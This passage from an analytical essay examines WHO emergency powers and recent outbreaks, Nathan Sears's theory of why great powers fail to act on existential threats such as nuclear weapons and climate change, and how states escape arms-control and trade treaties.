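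The WHO also has reasons to hold back from declaring an emergency. A declaration can damage the affected country's trade, and the WHO needs that country's cooperation to investigate the outbreak. The criticism over swine flu may also have made it more cautious. The emergency trap is a real temptation, but these pressures can outweigh it.

The Director-General's discretion has nevertheless grown. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox even though nine members of the committee opposed it and six were in favour. In May 2026 he declared one over Ebola in the DRC and Uganda before the committee had met. The WHO (2026) acknowledged that no Director-General had done this before. The committee agreed with him two days later, and the epidemic has since become one of the largest Ebola outbreaks ever recorded. He was right to hurry, but a future Director-General could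 use the precedent to bypass the committee with less reason.

### Separating the declaration from the response

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen accept that some emergencies are real and propose ways to contain the powers they create. They argue that the body that declares an emergency should not also choose the response. For example, a committee of member states could make the declaration, and only then could the Director-General recommend measures. The rules should limit those measures in advance, and a separate body, such as an assembly of states, a legal panel or another international organisation, should review them afterwards. The 2005 Regulations already required the WHO to respect human rights and avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, but they placed almost no limits on the decision to declare an emergency.

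Separating the two decisions would probably not have changed much in 2009. By June 11 the virus had reached 74 countries, so a committee of states using the same definition would almost certainly have declared a pandemic too. That declaration would still have triggered the eleven contracts, committing those governments to the expense without a separate decision. The committee might also have had its own conflicts of interest if its members had included countries with large vaccine industries.

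Limits set in advance would have been more useful, but some of them belonged in the vaccine contracts rather than in the WHO's rules. Governments could have made their purchases depend on severity, or kept the right to cancel orders if the virus proved mild. But severity is hard to judge early in an outbreak, when doctors mostly see the sickest patients, and vaccine takes months to produce. A government that waited for reliable figures might have received its vaccine after the worst was over.

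The reviews came too late to save the governments' money, but they led to changes. The WHO now publishes the names of its emergency committee members during an emergency. A quick outside review in the summer of 2009 might have exposed the experts' ties to companies while governments were still deciding how much vaccine to order.

### Compliance during COVID-19

The WHO noticed reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on December 31, 2019, and asked China for information the next day. The 2005 Regulations allowed the WHO to request information, but not to send investigators without China's permission. The emergency committee was divided when it met on January 22 and 23, and Tedros declared an emergency on January 30. An independent panel set up at the request of the WHO's members later concluded that he could have done so on January 22.

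Tedros advised governments not to restrict travel or trade. A day later the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China, and by late April every country had travel restrictions of some kind. Many governments did not notify the WHO of their measures on time. Many also did too little in other respects, making few preparations in February and acting only after Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic on March 11, although the word then had no legal effect under the Regulations.

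Ignoring the WHO's advice sometimes saved lives. New Zealand went against its advice on travel by closing the border to almost all foreigners in March 2020, and had far fewer deaths per person in the first two years of the pandemic than most rich countries. If the WHO could have enforced that advice, the border might have stayed open, and other countries could not have learned from New Zealand's example.

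### New rules without new powers

In June 2024 the World Health Assembly amended the Regulations to create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The disease must be spreading widely in several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require a faster and broader international response. This partly addresses the complaint about swine flu, since spread alone is no longer enough. The Director-General still decides what counts as a high risk, and the resulting recommendations remain non-binding.

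The amendments took effect in September 2025 for states that had not opted out. The United States, Israel and Italy were among those that rejected them. American officials argued that the amendments threatened the country's right to make its own health policy. The opt-out procedure lets the WHO change the law for most of the world within about a year, but the changes do not bind a government that rejects them.

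Governments separately negotiated the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preparing for pandemics and sharing vaccines. The Assembly adopted it on May 20, 2025, according to the WHO. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. Under one clause, nothing in the agreement can be read as giving the WHO power to change national laws or order governments to ban travellers, require vaccination or impose lockdowns. The treaty's supporters needed this clause partly because opponents had told voters that it would give the WHO these powers.

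The agreement is not yet in force, because governments have not finished its annex on pathogens. Under the proposed system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and would get fairer access to the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. In September, negotiators were still discussing which pathogens to include and what laboratories and databases would have to do (Ramakrishnan, *WHO*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador described significant progress (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target for finishing the annex is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The Assembly must adopt the annex before countries can sign the agreement, and sixty countries must then ratify it before it takes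 effect.

### A weaker WHO and a second decider

The United States, long the WHO's largest funder, left in January 2026. The WHO had already cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It also lost 2,371 of its 9,401 staff, according to the Taiwanese news report *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026). China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but the same report found no record of any payment 17 months later. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) notes that China now pays the largest membership fee but gave little in voluntary donations in 2025. The Director-General can still declare an emergency, but the WHO has fewer people to detect outbreaks and help contain them.

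The WHO is also no longer the only international body that declares health emergencies. On August 13, 2024, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, made its first such declaration, calling mpox a continental emergency. The WHO declared a global emergency the next day. When the WHO ended its emergency in September 2025, Africa CDC kept its own in place.

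The two bodies had therefore reached different conclusions about the same disease. This did little harm, because they were responsible for different areas and neither could give orders. A second body can even be useful if the first is slow to raise the alarm.

### The Ebola emergency of 2026

When Tedros declared the Ebola emergency on May 17, 2026, he advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) argues that such measures drive people to unmonitored crossings and can obstruct the medical response. On May 18 the United States barred certain foreigners who had recently been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan, as CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States* explains. On May 22, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026)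 repeated the advice against refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries.

The United States also reportedly urged European governments to adopt similar bans before the football World Cup. Belgium refused, according to E&E News' *WHO Europe counters US fears over Ebola at World Cup*. In July the United States extended its restrictions to its own citizens, who had to wait 21 days after leaving the DRC before they could return (Xinhua, *U.S. renews Ebola travel rules for citizens leaving DR Congo*, 2026).

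Several countries tightened their travel rules because of the WHO's declaration, according to Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026). A declaration meant to bring help can lead to the restrictions the WHO advises against. This gives governments a reason to hide their next outbreak, as they did under the old Regulations. In June Tedros asked countries to reconsider their restrictions on Uganda because it was reporting its cases openly, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). Uganda declared its outbreak over on July 28, but Uganda Online's *Ebola* (2026) reports that the American restrictions were still in place in October.

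*Mother Nature Is Screaming*, an opinion article from the Milbank Memorial Fund, argues that the travel bans violate the Regulations. This charge is difficult to press against the United States because the Regulations bind countries mainly through WHO membership. Africa CDC was more conciliatory. According to HealthTimes, it acknowledged countries' sovereign right to protect their populations but opposed broad bans.

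The epidemic had larger causes than the dispute over borders. In WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026), the committee blamed armed conflict, distrust of the authorities and poor coordination for the failure to control the epidemic. By November 17, WHO (2026) had received reports of more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. Tedros had declared the emergency when laboratories had confirmed only ten cases, but he could not stop the fighting or make people trust the health workers.

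## Why have states put national security first?

The Director-General of the WHO can warn the world of a danger, but governments can ignore the warning. Nathan Sears, who proposed the idea of existential security, studied why states so seldom take extraordinary action against dangers that could destroy civilisation, even when credible people tell them that humanity's survival is at stake. He concluded that a few great powers decide whether such warnings succeed, and that these powers usually fear one another more than they fear the danger.

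Sears developed this theory in his doctoral dissertation, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023). He died before he could turn it into a book.

### How warnings fail

Sears called this pattern macrosecuritisation failure. It occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents a danger as a threat to humanity's survival and proposes extraordinary action to escape it, but states do too little to remove or control the danger. The term does not cover warnings from people without such a claim, or warnings about dangers nobody could prevent.

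In Sears's theory, the great powers are both the main securitising actors and the main audience, because no world body can speak or act for humanity's security. Their leaders make the claims that matter most, and anyone else with a warning, such as a group of scientists, has to convince them. In a paper whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he used an unusual definition of a great power: a state whose own capabilities could endanger humanity. He assessed eight leading states for nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence, and only China, Russia and the United States qualified. So the governments that most need to accept a warning are often the ones whose weapons or emissions it is about.

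People within each great power disagree about how to understand the same danger. Some see the weapon or technology itself as the threat, and think all states should restrain themselves because everyone is at risk. Others see the threat as a rival that might get ahead, and want their own country to get ahead first. The facts often support both views. In 1945, a physicist could argue that atomic bombs might one day destroy every large city, and a general could agree and conclude that his country should have the most bombs. Sears held that claims made on behalf of humanity fail when fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger.

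He proposed that three things influence which account wins. The first is the stability of the distribution of power, since a government that expects to be overtaken may be more anxious to keep any advantage. The second is domestic politics, where scientists and campaigners may compete with the armed forces for a leader's attention. The third is leaders' beliefs about what threatens them.

### Ten warnings and their results

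Sears compared ten attempts to have a danger treated as a threat to all humanity. He studied three in depth: the atomic negotiations of the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014. One of the other seven concerned nuclear winter, the worldwide cold and crop failure that smoke from burning cities might cause. Scientists first described it in detail in 1983.

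Four of the ten attempts succeeded at least in part. In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023) calls it "an excellent puzzle" that the great powers agreed to act on some of these dangers but not others.

| Danger | What states did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy in the 1940s | Negotiated over international control, then built national arsenals | Failure |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Most states promised in a 1968 treaty, or later, not to acquire them | Partial success |
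| Biological weapons | Banned them in a 1972 treaty without inspections | Partial success |
| Ozone hole | Agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals responsible, and later phased most of them out | Partial success |
| Nuclear winter | The United States and the Soviet Union began large arms cuts in the late 1980s | Partial success |
| Global warming | Signed a 1992 convention without binding limits on emissions | Failure |
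| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | 122 states adopted a ban in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined | Failure |
| Artificial intelligence | Kept competing to develop more capable systems | Failure |
| Climate emergency | Many governments declared emergencies while global emissions stayed near record levels | Failure |
| Biodiversity loss | Set twenty targets for 2020 and fully met none | Failure |

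### The plan to control atomic energy

The atomic negotiations are especially useful for examining the theory because the governments that had built the bomb made the claim for humanity themselves. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there could be no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission made up of the eleven Security Council members and Canada. The Assembly asked the commission for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals and to protect states that complied from those that cheated.

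American officials disagreed about how long their monopoly on the atomic bomb would last. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, thought that the bomb's secrets were mostly scientific and that other countries would soon discover them, so he wanted to approach Moscow directly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four.

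The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to design a control system. Acheson relied on a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public electricity agency, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did much of the panel's thinking. The panel soon decided that inspections alone would fail. Reactors and bombs need the same materials, so a government could build a plant for electricity and later use it for weapons, and inspectors could not tell whether it intended to.

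The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium mines and own the plants that made material usable in bombs. Cheating would then be much easier to recognise, because any government that mined uranium or ran such a plant on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave. Countries could still run small research reactors and use radioactive materials in medicine.

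The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory. A seizure would be obvious, and the state would still need many months to make bombs, giving other countries time to respond. The planners relied on this warning and proposed no system of punishments. Their report is probably the closest a great power's government has come to designing a global authority over a threat to humanity.

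President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier with many friends in Congress, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch kept the international authority but believed that a treaty without penalties would be worthless, so he insisted on swift and certain punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson thought this would add nothing except a reason for the Soviet Union to refuse. Only a war could punish a great power that broke the treaty, and a veto could not stop other countries from going to war.

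Under the proposal Baruch presented on June 14, 1946, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have to admit foreign surveyors and inspectors while the Americans still had the bomb. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm themselves.

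The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order five days after Baruch's speech. All states would sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of its taking effect. Each government would pass laws to punish violators in its own country, and the Security Council veto would stay. Discussions about checking compliance would continue separately. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would therefore have had to destroy them before it could be sure the Soviet Union was not making its own.

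Each government was asking the other to take the first risk, and both were preparing for the talks to fail. On July 1, 1946, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. In August 1945 Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and his scientists started their first reactor on December 25, 1946. On December 30 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

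The vote isolated the Soviet Union but could not bind it. Talks continued until June 1948, when the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's work, and the Council instead sent the reports to the General Assembly. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

### Was agreement ever possible?

Historians disagree about who was responsible. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concluded that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had been more open with him. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither side was willing to take the risks the other required. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko put more of the blame on Washington in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008). After news broke in early 1946 that Soviet spies had stolen atomic secrets, they argue, Truman's government backed a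 plan it expected Moscow to reject.

Holloway's view is probably closest to the truth, because the Soviet project was already ten months old when Baruch spoke, and Stalin's government rarely let foreigners inspect anything. But nobody can be certain, because the United States never tested Stalin by making a concession first.

Sears's three influences fit the case fairly well. The war had destroyed the old balance of power, and no one knew how long the American lead would last. American scientists campaigned hard for international control, and in May 1946 Albert Einstein became chairman of a new committee to raise money for the cause. Soviet scientists could not campaign in public, and the former secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria supervised their work on the bomb. Stalin appears to have seen the American bomb mainly as a way to put pressure on him. In September 1946 he told a journalist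 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

### Doubt first, then dependence

Uncertainty about the danger may be part of the explanation, along with rivalry. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work but gives this uncertainty more weight. In 1945 people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. Some leading scientists and politicians wanted international control or even a world government. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea.

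By the time most people recognised the danger of nuclear weapons, governments had organised alliances, armed services and war plans around them. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar David Collingridge. A new technology is easiest to control while its effects are still unknown, but by the time they are clear, so many people depend on it that it is hard to control.

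The article also argues that nuclear deterrence is attractive because it seems to make major wars rarer, even though the next one could be far worse. Suppose it prevents conventional wars but carries a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. A president who serves four years faces a risk of about 4% and can hope to leave office before a nuclear war starts. Over a century the risk grows to about 63%, but most of it falls on people who cannot vote yet. Each new government has the same reason to leave the problem to the next one.

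*Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) describes deterrence as a "front-loaded good", because its benefits come early and much of its expected harm comes later. According to Rendall, recent surveys show that Americans and Russians consider nuclear war surprisingly likely. But few people name it among their country's biggest problems, apparently because it seems distant and they think they can do nothing about it.

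This explanation could also apply where states have no enemy. The 2026 article gives the example of spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. If governments relied on this and kept burning fossil fuels, a war or pandemic that interrupted the spraying could make temperatures rise sharply. A government might still choose to spray, because the interruption would probably not happen during its own term.

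### Treating the danger as permanent

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, attribute the difficulty to how states understand time. Governments plan as if the world of sovereign states will continue indefinitely. People who warn that humanity may soon end challenge that assumption. They often challenge the states themselves too, because the remedies they propose tend to limit state sovereignty. Officials therefore tend to "eternalize" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with forever.

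Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace this habit through the atomic negotiations of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. Early in the climate talks, a 1988 conference of scientists and officials in Toronto warned that changing the atmosphere could have consequences "second only to a global nuclear war". Four years later, governments signed a convention that aimed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level while letting economic development continue, but set no date for reaching that level. Climate change became a permanent subject of diplomacy, discussed at an annual conference.

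Some of this was reasonable, because nobody could have stopped using fossil fuels in 1992 without causing enormous suffering. A slow danger may require permanent institutions. The habit is more worrying with nuclear weapons, because a small yearly risk adds up for as long as the weapons exist.

### Deterrence as part of who a state is

In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Rhys Lewis-Jones argues that nuclear-armed states keep their weapons partly because the weapons support a stable sense of who they are, which scholars call "ontological security" and distinguish from physical safety. A government that has described itself for decades as a nuclear power and the protector of its allies would have to become a different kind of state in order to disarm. Lewis-Jones therefore thinks it may keep relying on deterrence even when deterrence makes its own population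 less safe.

British politics in 1946 offers some support for this. In October, while the Atomic Energy Commission was still meeting, ministers worried that Britain could not afford its own bomb. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin insisted that Britain must have one with a British flag on top, because he did not want any future Foreign Secretary to be talked to the way the American Secretary of State had just talked to him. He was thinking about status as much as about a Soviet attack.

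Identity could also help disarmament. Lewis-Jones points out that liberal states consider themselves decent and law-abiding, which is hard to reconcile with a threat to burn cities. In 1987 New Zealand banned nuclear weapons from its territory and waters. The policy ended its close alliance with the United States, and many New Zealanders now regard the ban as part of their national identity. But New Zealand had no bombs to give up and no nuclear-armed neighbour.

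Lewis-Jones adds in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* that deterrence is itself a successful security claim, though one that governments now seldom need to state. The case for the national arsenal is built into everyday routine, and submarines go on patrol and budgets pass without anyone announcing an emergency. Campaigners for humanity still have to make a dramatic case.

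### What evidence would separate the explanations?

All four explanations predict that nuclear-armed states will keep their weapons, so the fact that they do cannot show which explanation is right. Their predictions differ more about what happens when rivalry fades. According to the American political scientist Mearsheimer (2025), the United States was the only great power from 1991 to 2017. If rivalry is the main obstacle, this period was the best chance since 1946 to abolish nuclear weapons.

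After the Cold War, the United States and Russia cut their nuclear stockpiles by more than three-quarters, much as Sears's theory would suggest. But both kept deterrence, although the ideological contest that had justified it was over. Russia even dropped the Soviet promise never to use nuclear weapons first, because its conventional forces had weakened. Sears's concern with the stability of power can explain the Russian decision. The American decision fits better with lock-in or identity, since no other country came close to its military strength.

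Climate policy in the same period is stronger evidence that rivalry is not the only obstacle. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. Senators worried about jobs and competitors, and few thought emission cuts would expose the country to attack.

Leaders' private papers could distinguish between the explanations more directly. Evidence that a leader believed the bomb might end civilisation but built it from fear of a rival would support Sears's theory. The lock-in account would fit better if the leader doubted the danger. Uchaev and Kvartalnov would expect officials to discuss nuclear weapons as a permanent fact of life. The best evidence for the identity explanation would be a government that kept its nuclear weapons after its own military advisers said the weapons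 added nothing to its safety.

Countries that have given up nuclear weapons offer limited help in choosing between rivalry, lock-in and identity as explanations. South Africa, which dismantled its six bombs around 1990, fits all three equally well. By then Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and Soviet power was collapsing, so South Africa had less to fear. Its arsenal was small and secret, and no alliance depended on it. Its government was also about to abandon apartheid and seek acceptance abroad.

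### How well does the theory explain the successes?

Ten cases are few for testing a theory with three influences. Even if each influence could only favour humanity or the nation, there would be eight combinations, and most would have at most one case. Researchers also have to avoid circular reasoning. If they decide which account won by checking whether states acted, the national account will win in every failure by definition. They would need to judge the debate inside each government first, preferably from records written before the outcome was known.

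Success is also hard to define. Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The convention did establish a rule that almost every state now accepts in public. But Sears's own definition of success requires a response that is enough to reduce or remove the danger, and one of the two superpowers secretly increased it.

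Nuclear winter raises a similar doubt. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that scientists' warnings had influenced him, and the large arms cuts began while he led the Soviet Union. But he also needed to save money and wanted better relations with the West. The remaining arsenals, about 12,000 warheads worldwide, are probably still large enough to cause a severe nuclear winter.

Belfield also asks why Sears left out the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defences against each other's missiles. Each agreed because it feared that the other would respond to better defences by building more missiles. The treaty made an arms race less likely while leaving both countries able to destroy each other. It is a good example of cooperation between rivals, but each was thinking about its own national security.

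The treaties on biological weapons and on the spread of nuclear weapons also date from the Cold War, so intense rivalry does not always prevent agreement. None of these treaties required the superpowers to give up the weapons they relied on most. The US military had come to see biological weapons as unreliable, and President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969 while keeping thousands of nuclear warheads. The atomic plan of 1946 would have required both sides to give up much more, because the Americans would have lost their monopoly and the Soviet Union its chance to catch up. How much each rival must give up may therefore be a better predictor of agreement than how intense the rivalry is.

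The response to the ozone hole was the clearest success, but it fits Sears's theory least well. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Several countries soon banned most CFC sprays. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production by half. They later strengthened the agreement to phase out CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

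No great power needed CFCs to defend itself. The American company DuPont, the world's largest producer, had been working on substitutes and expected to sell them. American officials compared the cost of replacing CFCs with the cost of extra skin cancers and found that the benefits of replacing them were far greater. Governments acted before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, so the warnings certainly mattered. But governments could act within normal politics, using ordinary tools such as production limits, trade rules and aid for poorer countries.

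This supports Hobson and Corry's doubts about Sears's largely positive view of security. If the best result came from regulation and cheap substitutes, reformers may achieve more by making the safe choice affordable than by declaring an emergency. Fossil fuels had no cheap substitute in 1992, but solar power and batteries have since become much cheaper. If emissions now fall mainly for that reason, climate change will look more like the ozone case and less like a test of whether great powers can put humanity first.

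Governments that rely on nuclear deterrence believe it has no such substitute. Better conventional weapons might replace some of its uses, but they can also alarm a rival.

### Is putting the nation first rational?

Realists, who explain world politics mainly through power and the fear of attack, think states put their own security first because of anarchy rather than a failure of understanding. Anarchy here means that no higher authority can protect states. According to *International Relations Theory*, structural realists think this, rather than human nature, forces states to rely on themselves. A government that disarms for humanity's sake has no one to enforce the agreement if its neighbour breaks it. Mearsheimer, in *International Security @ 50*, a summary of the 2026 article *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, describes security competition between great powers as endemic since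 industrialised states began to emerge around 1800.

Sears accepted much of this description but thought modern weapons had changed its implications. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, he argued that war, armed force and the balance of power suited an age in which a state could win and survive. A state can no longer secure its survival by these methods when a war could destroy both sides and everyone else. Realists can answer that this danger does not create anyone to enforce an agreement. Both arguments can be true, and together they explain why the security dilemma is so hard to escape.

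How much a government must trust its rival before it holds back depends on what it wants most. Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to build a new weapon. One of them gives a value of 10 to neither building it, 8 to building it alone, 4 to both building it and 0 to being the only one without it. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10*p* and building is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 4. Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. A rational government that would prefer a world without the weapon will therefore still build it if it thinks its rival is less likely than that to hold back.

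Early warning can reduce the trust required. If inspectors would expose cheating soon enough for the victim to catch up, being cheated might be worth 3 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 7*p* + 3 and is the better choice whenever *p* is above one-third. But if a government values building the weapon alone at 12, because it wants to dominate its rival, it will build the weapon no matter what it expects the rival to do, and inspections that only soften the victim's loss will not change that.

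These numbers are invented, but they help explain the disagreement over 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan was designed to give early warning, which could have helped if both governments mainly feared being left behind. If Stalin wanted a bomb even in a world where the Americans had none, the plan would have failed with or without Baruch's changes. A realist can therefore put the nation first and still support an international authority, if joining is safer than staying out. Lewis-Jones comes to a similar view from the opposite direction and argues that existential security will not succeed unless states come to see it as part of their national security.

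## Can a treaty bind states that fear for their survival?

If rival governments thought an international authority was safer than an arms race, they would probably create one by treaty. But a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, as the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties confirms. An authority with priority over national security would have to bind governments even when they thought obeying it might destroy them, which is when they are most likely to withhold consent.

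A promise can legally bind a government that later regrets it. For example, a government must repay a loan that its predecessor took out, even if it thinks the loan was foolish. But governments usually write security treaties that let them withdraw, and a government with no legal way out can still disobey.

### How states keep the last word

A state can avoid being bound by a treaty by not ratifying it, or formally accepting it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, bringing the number of missing ratifications to nine. The ban is therefore not in force, although the treaty's organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect underground explosions.

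A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes some of its duties. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. Many governments, including those of Britain, France and the Soviet Union, reserved the right to retaliate with these weapons, so for them the ban was little more than a promise not to use them first.

Most arms control treaties let members leave. Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and say what the events are. The state itself makes the decision, so no other government or international body has to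 accept its security claim.

The United States used a very similar clause to leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It gave six months' notice in December 2001, citing the danger that terrorists and hostile governments might acquire weapons of mass destruction, and left in June 2002 despite Russia's objections.

### North Korea leaves and Iran considers it

North Korea first gave notice that it was leaving the NPT in March 1993. According to Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), it complained about a military exercise it found threatening and about inspectors it considered biased from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that members are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its reactors in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new power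 reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Chronology*). The announcement (KCNA, *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, 2003) is a clear case of national securitisation. The government declared that American hostility threatened the state's supreme interests, called its withdrawal self-defence and accused the IAEA of serving Washington. It also denied that it intended to make nuclear weapons, but it tested one in October 2006.

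Even if other governments rejected North Korea's one-day notice, a new three-month notice period would have ended on April 10, 2003. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, China and Russia blocked a Security Council statement on the matter. The treaty's members have never formally settled whether North Korea left. At a meeting that spring, the chairman avoided the question by keeping the country's nameplate himself.

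Iran may also leave the treaty. The United States and Israel have attacked nuclear sites there that were under IAEA inspection, and some Iranian politicians now question the value of membership. Members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill in September 2026, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), from Iran's state-run Press TV. *Fars* (2026), from the Russian parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta, reports that on November 23 the chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee offered to pass such a law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave, which they had not yet done.

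### The return of landmines

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is stricter. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep the weapons, and they cannot make reservations. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a state that is at war at that point remains bound until the war ends.

Several of Russia's neighbours joined the Ottawa Treaty on landmines when an invasion seemed unlikely. Lithuania ratified it in 2003, Estonia and Latvia joined in the next two years, and Finland ratified it in 2012, followed by Poland (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2026). All five reconsidered after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Baltic states gave notice of withdrawal on June 27, 2025, Finland on July 10 and Poland on August 20 (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban*, 2025). All five have now left (Global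 Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). In March 2025, Lithuania had also become the first country to leave the treaty banning cluster munitions.

Ukraine could not leave the landmine treaty because it was already at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty while the fighting lasted. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign behind the ban, calls the suspension unlawful, and according to Global Rift, Canada and the UN agree that the treaty does not allow one. UN News (2025) mentions signs that Ukraine had used mines in 2024 and 2025. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively, so Ukraine would have been following a rule that its invader did not.

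The ban has still achieved a great deal. It has 162 members, and 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But most of those countries were not expecting an invasion. The five that left still knew that mines kill civilians, but they had come to think they were more likely to need them.

### Security exceptions in trade law

A security exception lets a state break a treaty's rules without leaving the treaty. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers, has one in Article XXI. The article allows a government to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war and any other "emergency in international relations".

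In 2016 Russia began to restrict Ukrainian goods that crossed its territory by road and rail on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia replied that each state was the only judge of its own security, and the United States agreed. In April 2019 a WTO panel, in the organisation's first ruling on the national security exception, held that it could decide whether an emergency existed. Russia could decide which interests were at stake and what was necessary to protect them, but it had to act in good faith, and its measures had to have some plausible connection with the emergency. Russia won because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine since 2014 amounted to an emergency.

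The ruling gave outsiders a limited but useful power to reject a false claim of emergency. In December 2022 other panels took the same approach and ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, which the United States had defended as security measures. American officials refused to let the WTO decide what their country's security required. They appealed to its appeals court, which had no judges because the United States had blocked their appointment, so the rulings against the tariffs never became binding. A great power that will not accept an outside judgement about steel is unlikely to accept one about nuclear weapons.

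### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a treaty bans a weapon and a government considers building it in secret. Obeying is worth 0 to the government, and cheating successfully is worth 10. Getting caught is worth −40, because other countries impose sanctions and the government has to give up the weapon. If inspectors have a chance *d* of catching it, cheating is worth 10(1 − *d*) − 40*d* on average, or 10 − 50*d*. This is negative whenever *d* is above 20%, so a fairly weak inspectorate is enough to deter cheating.

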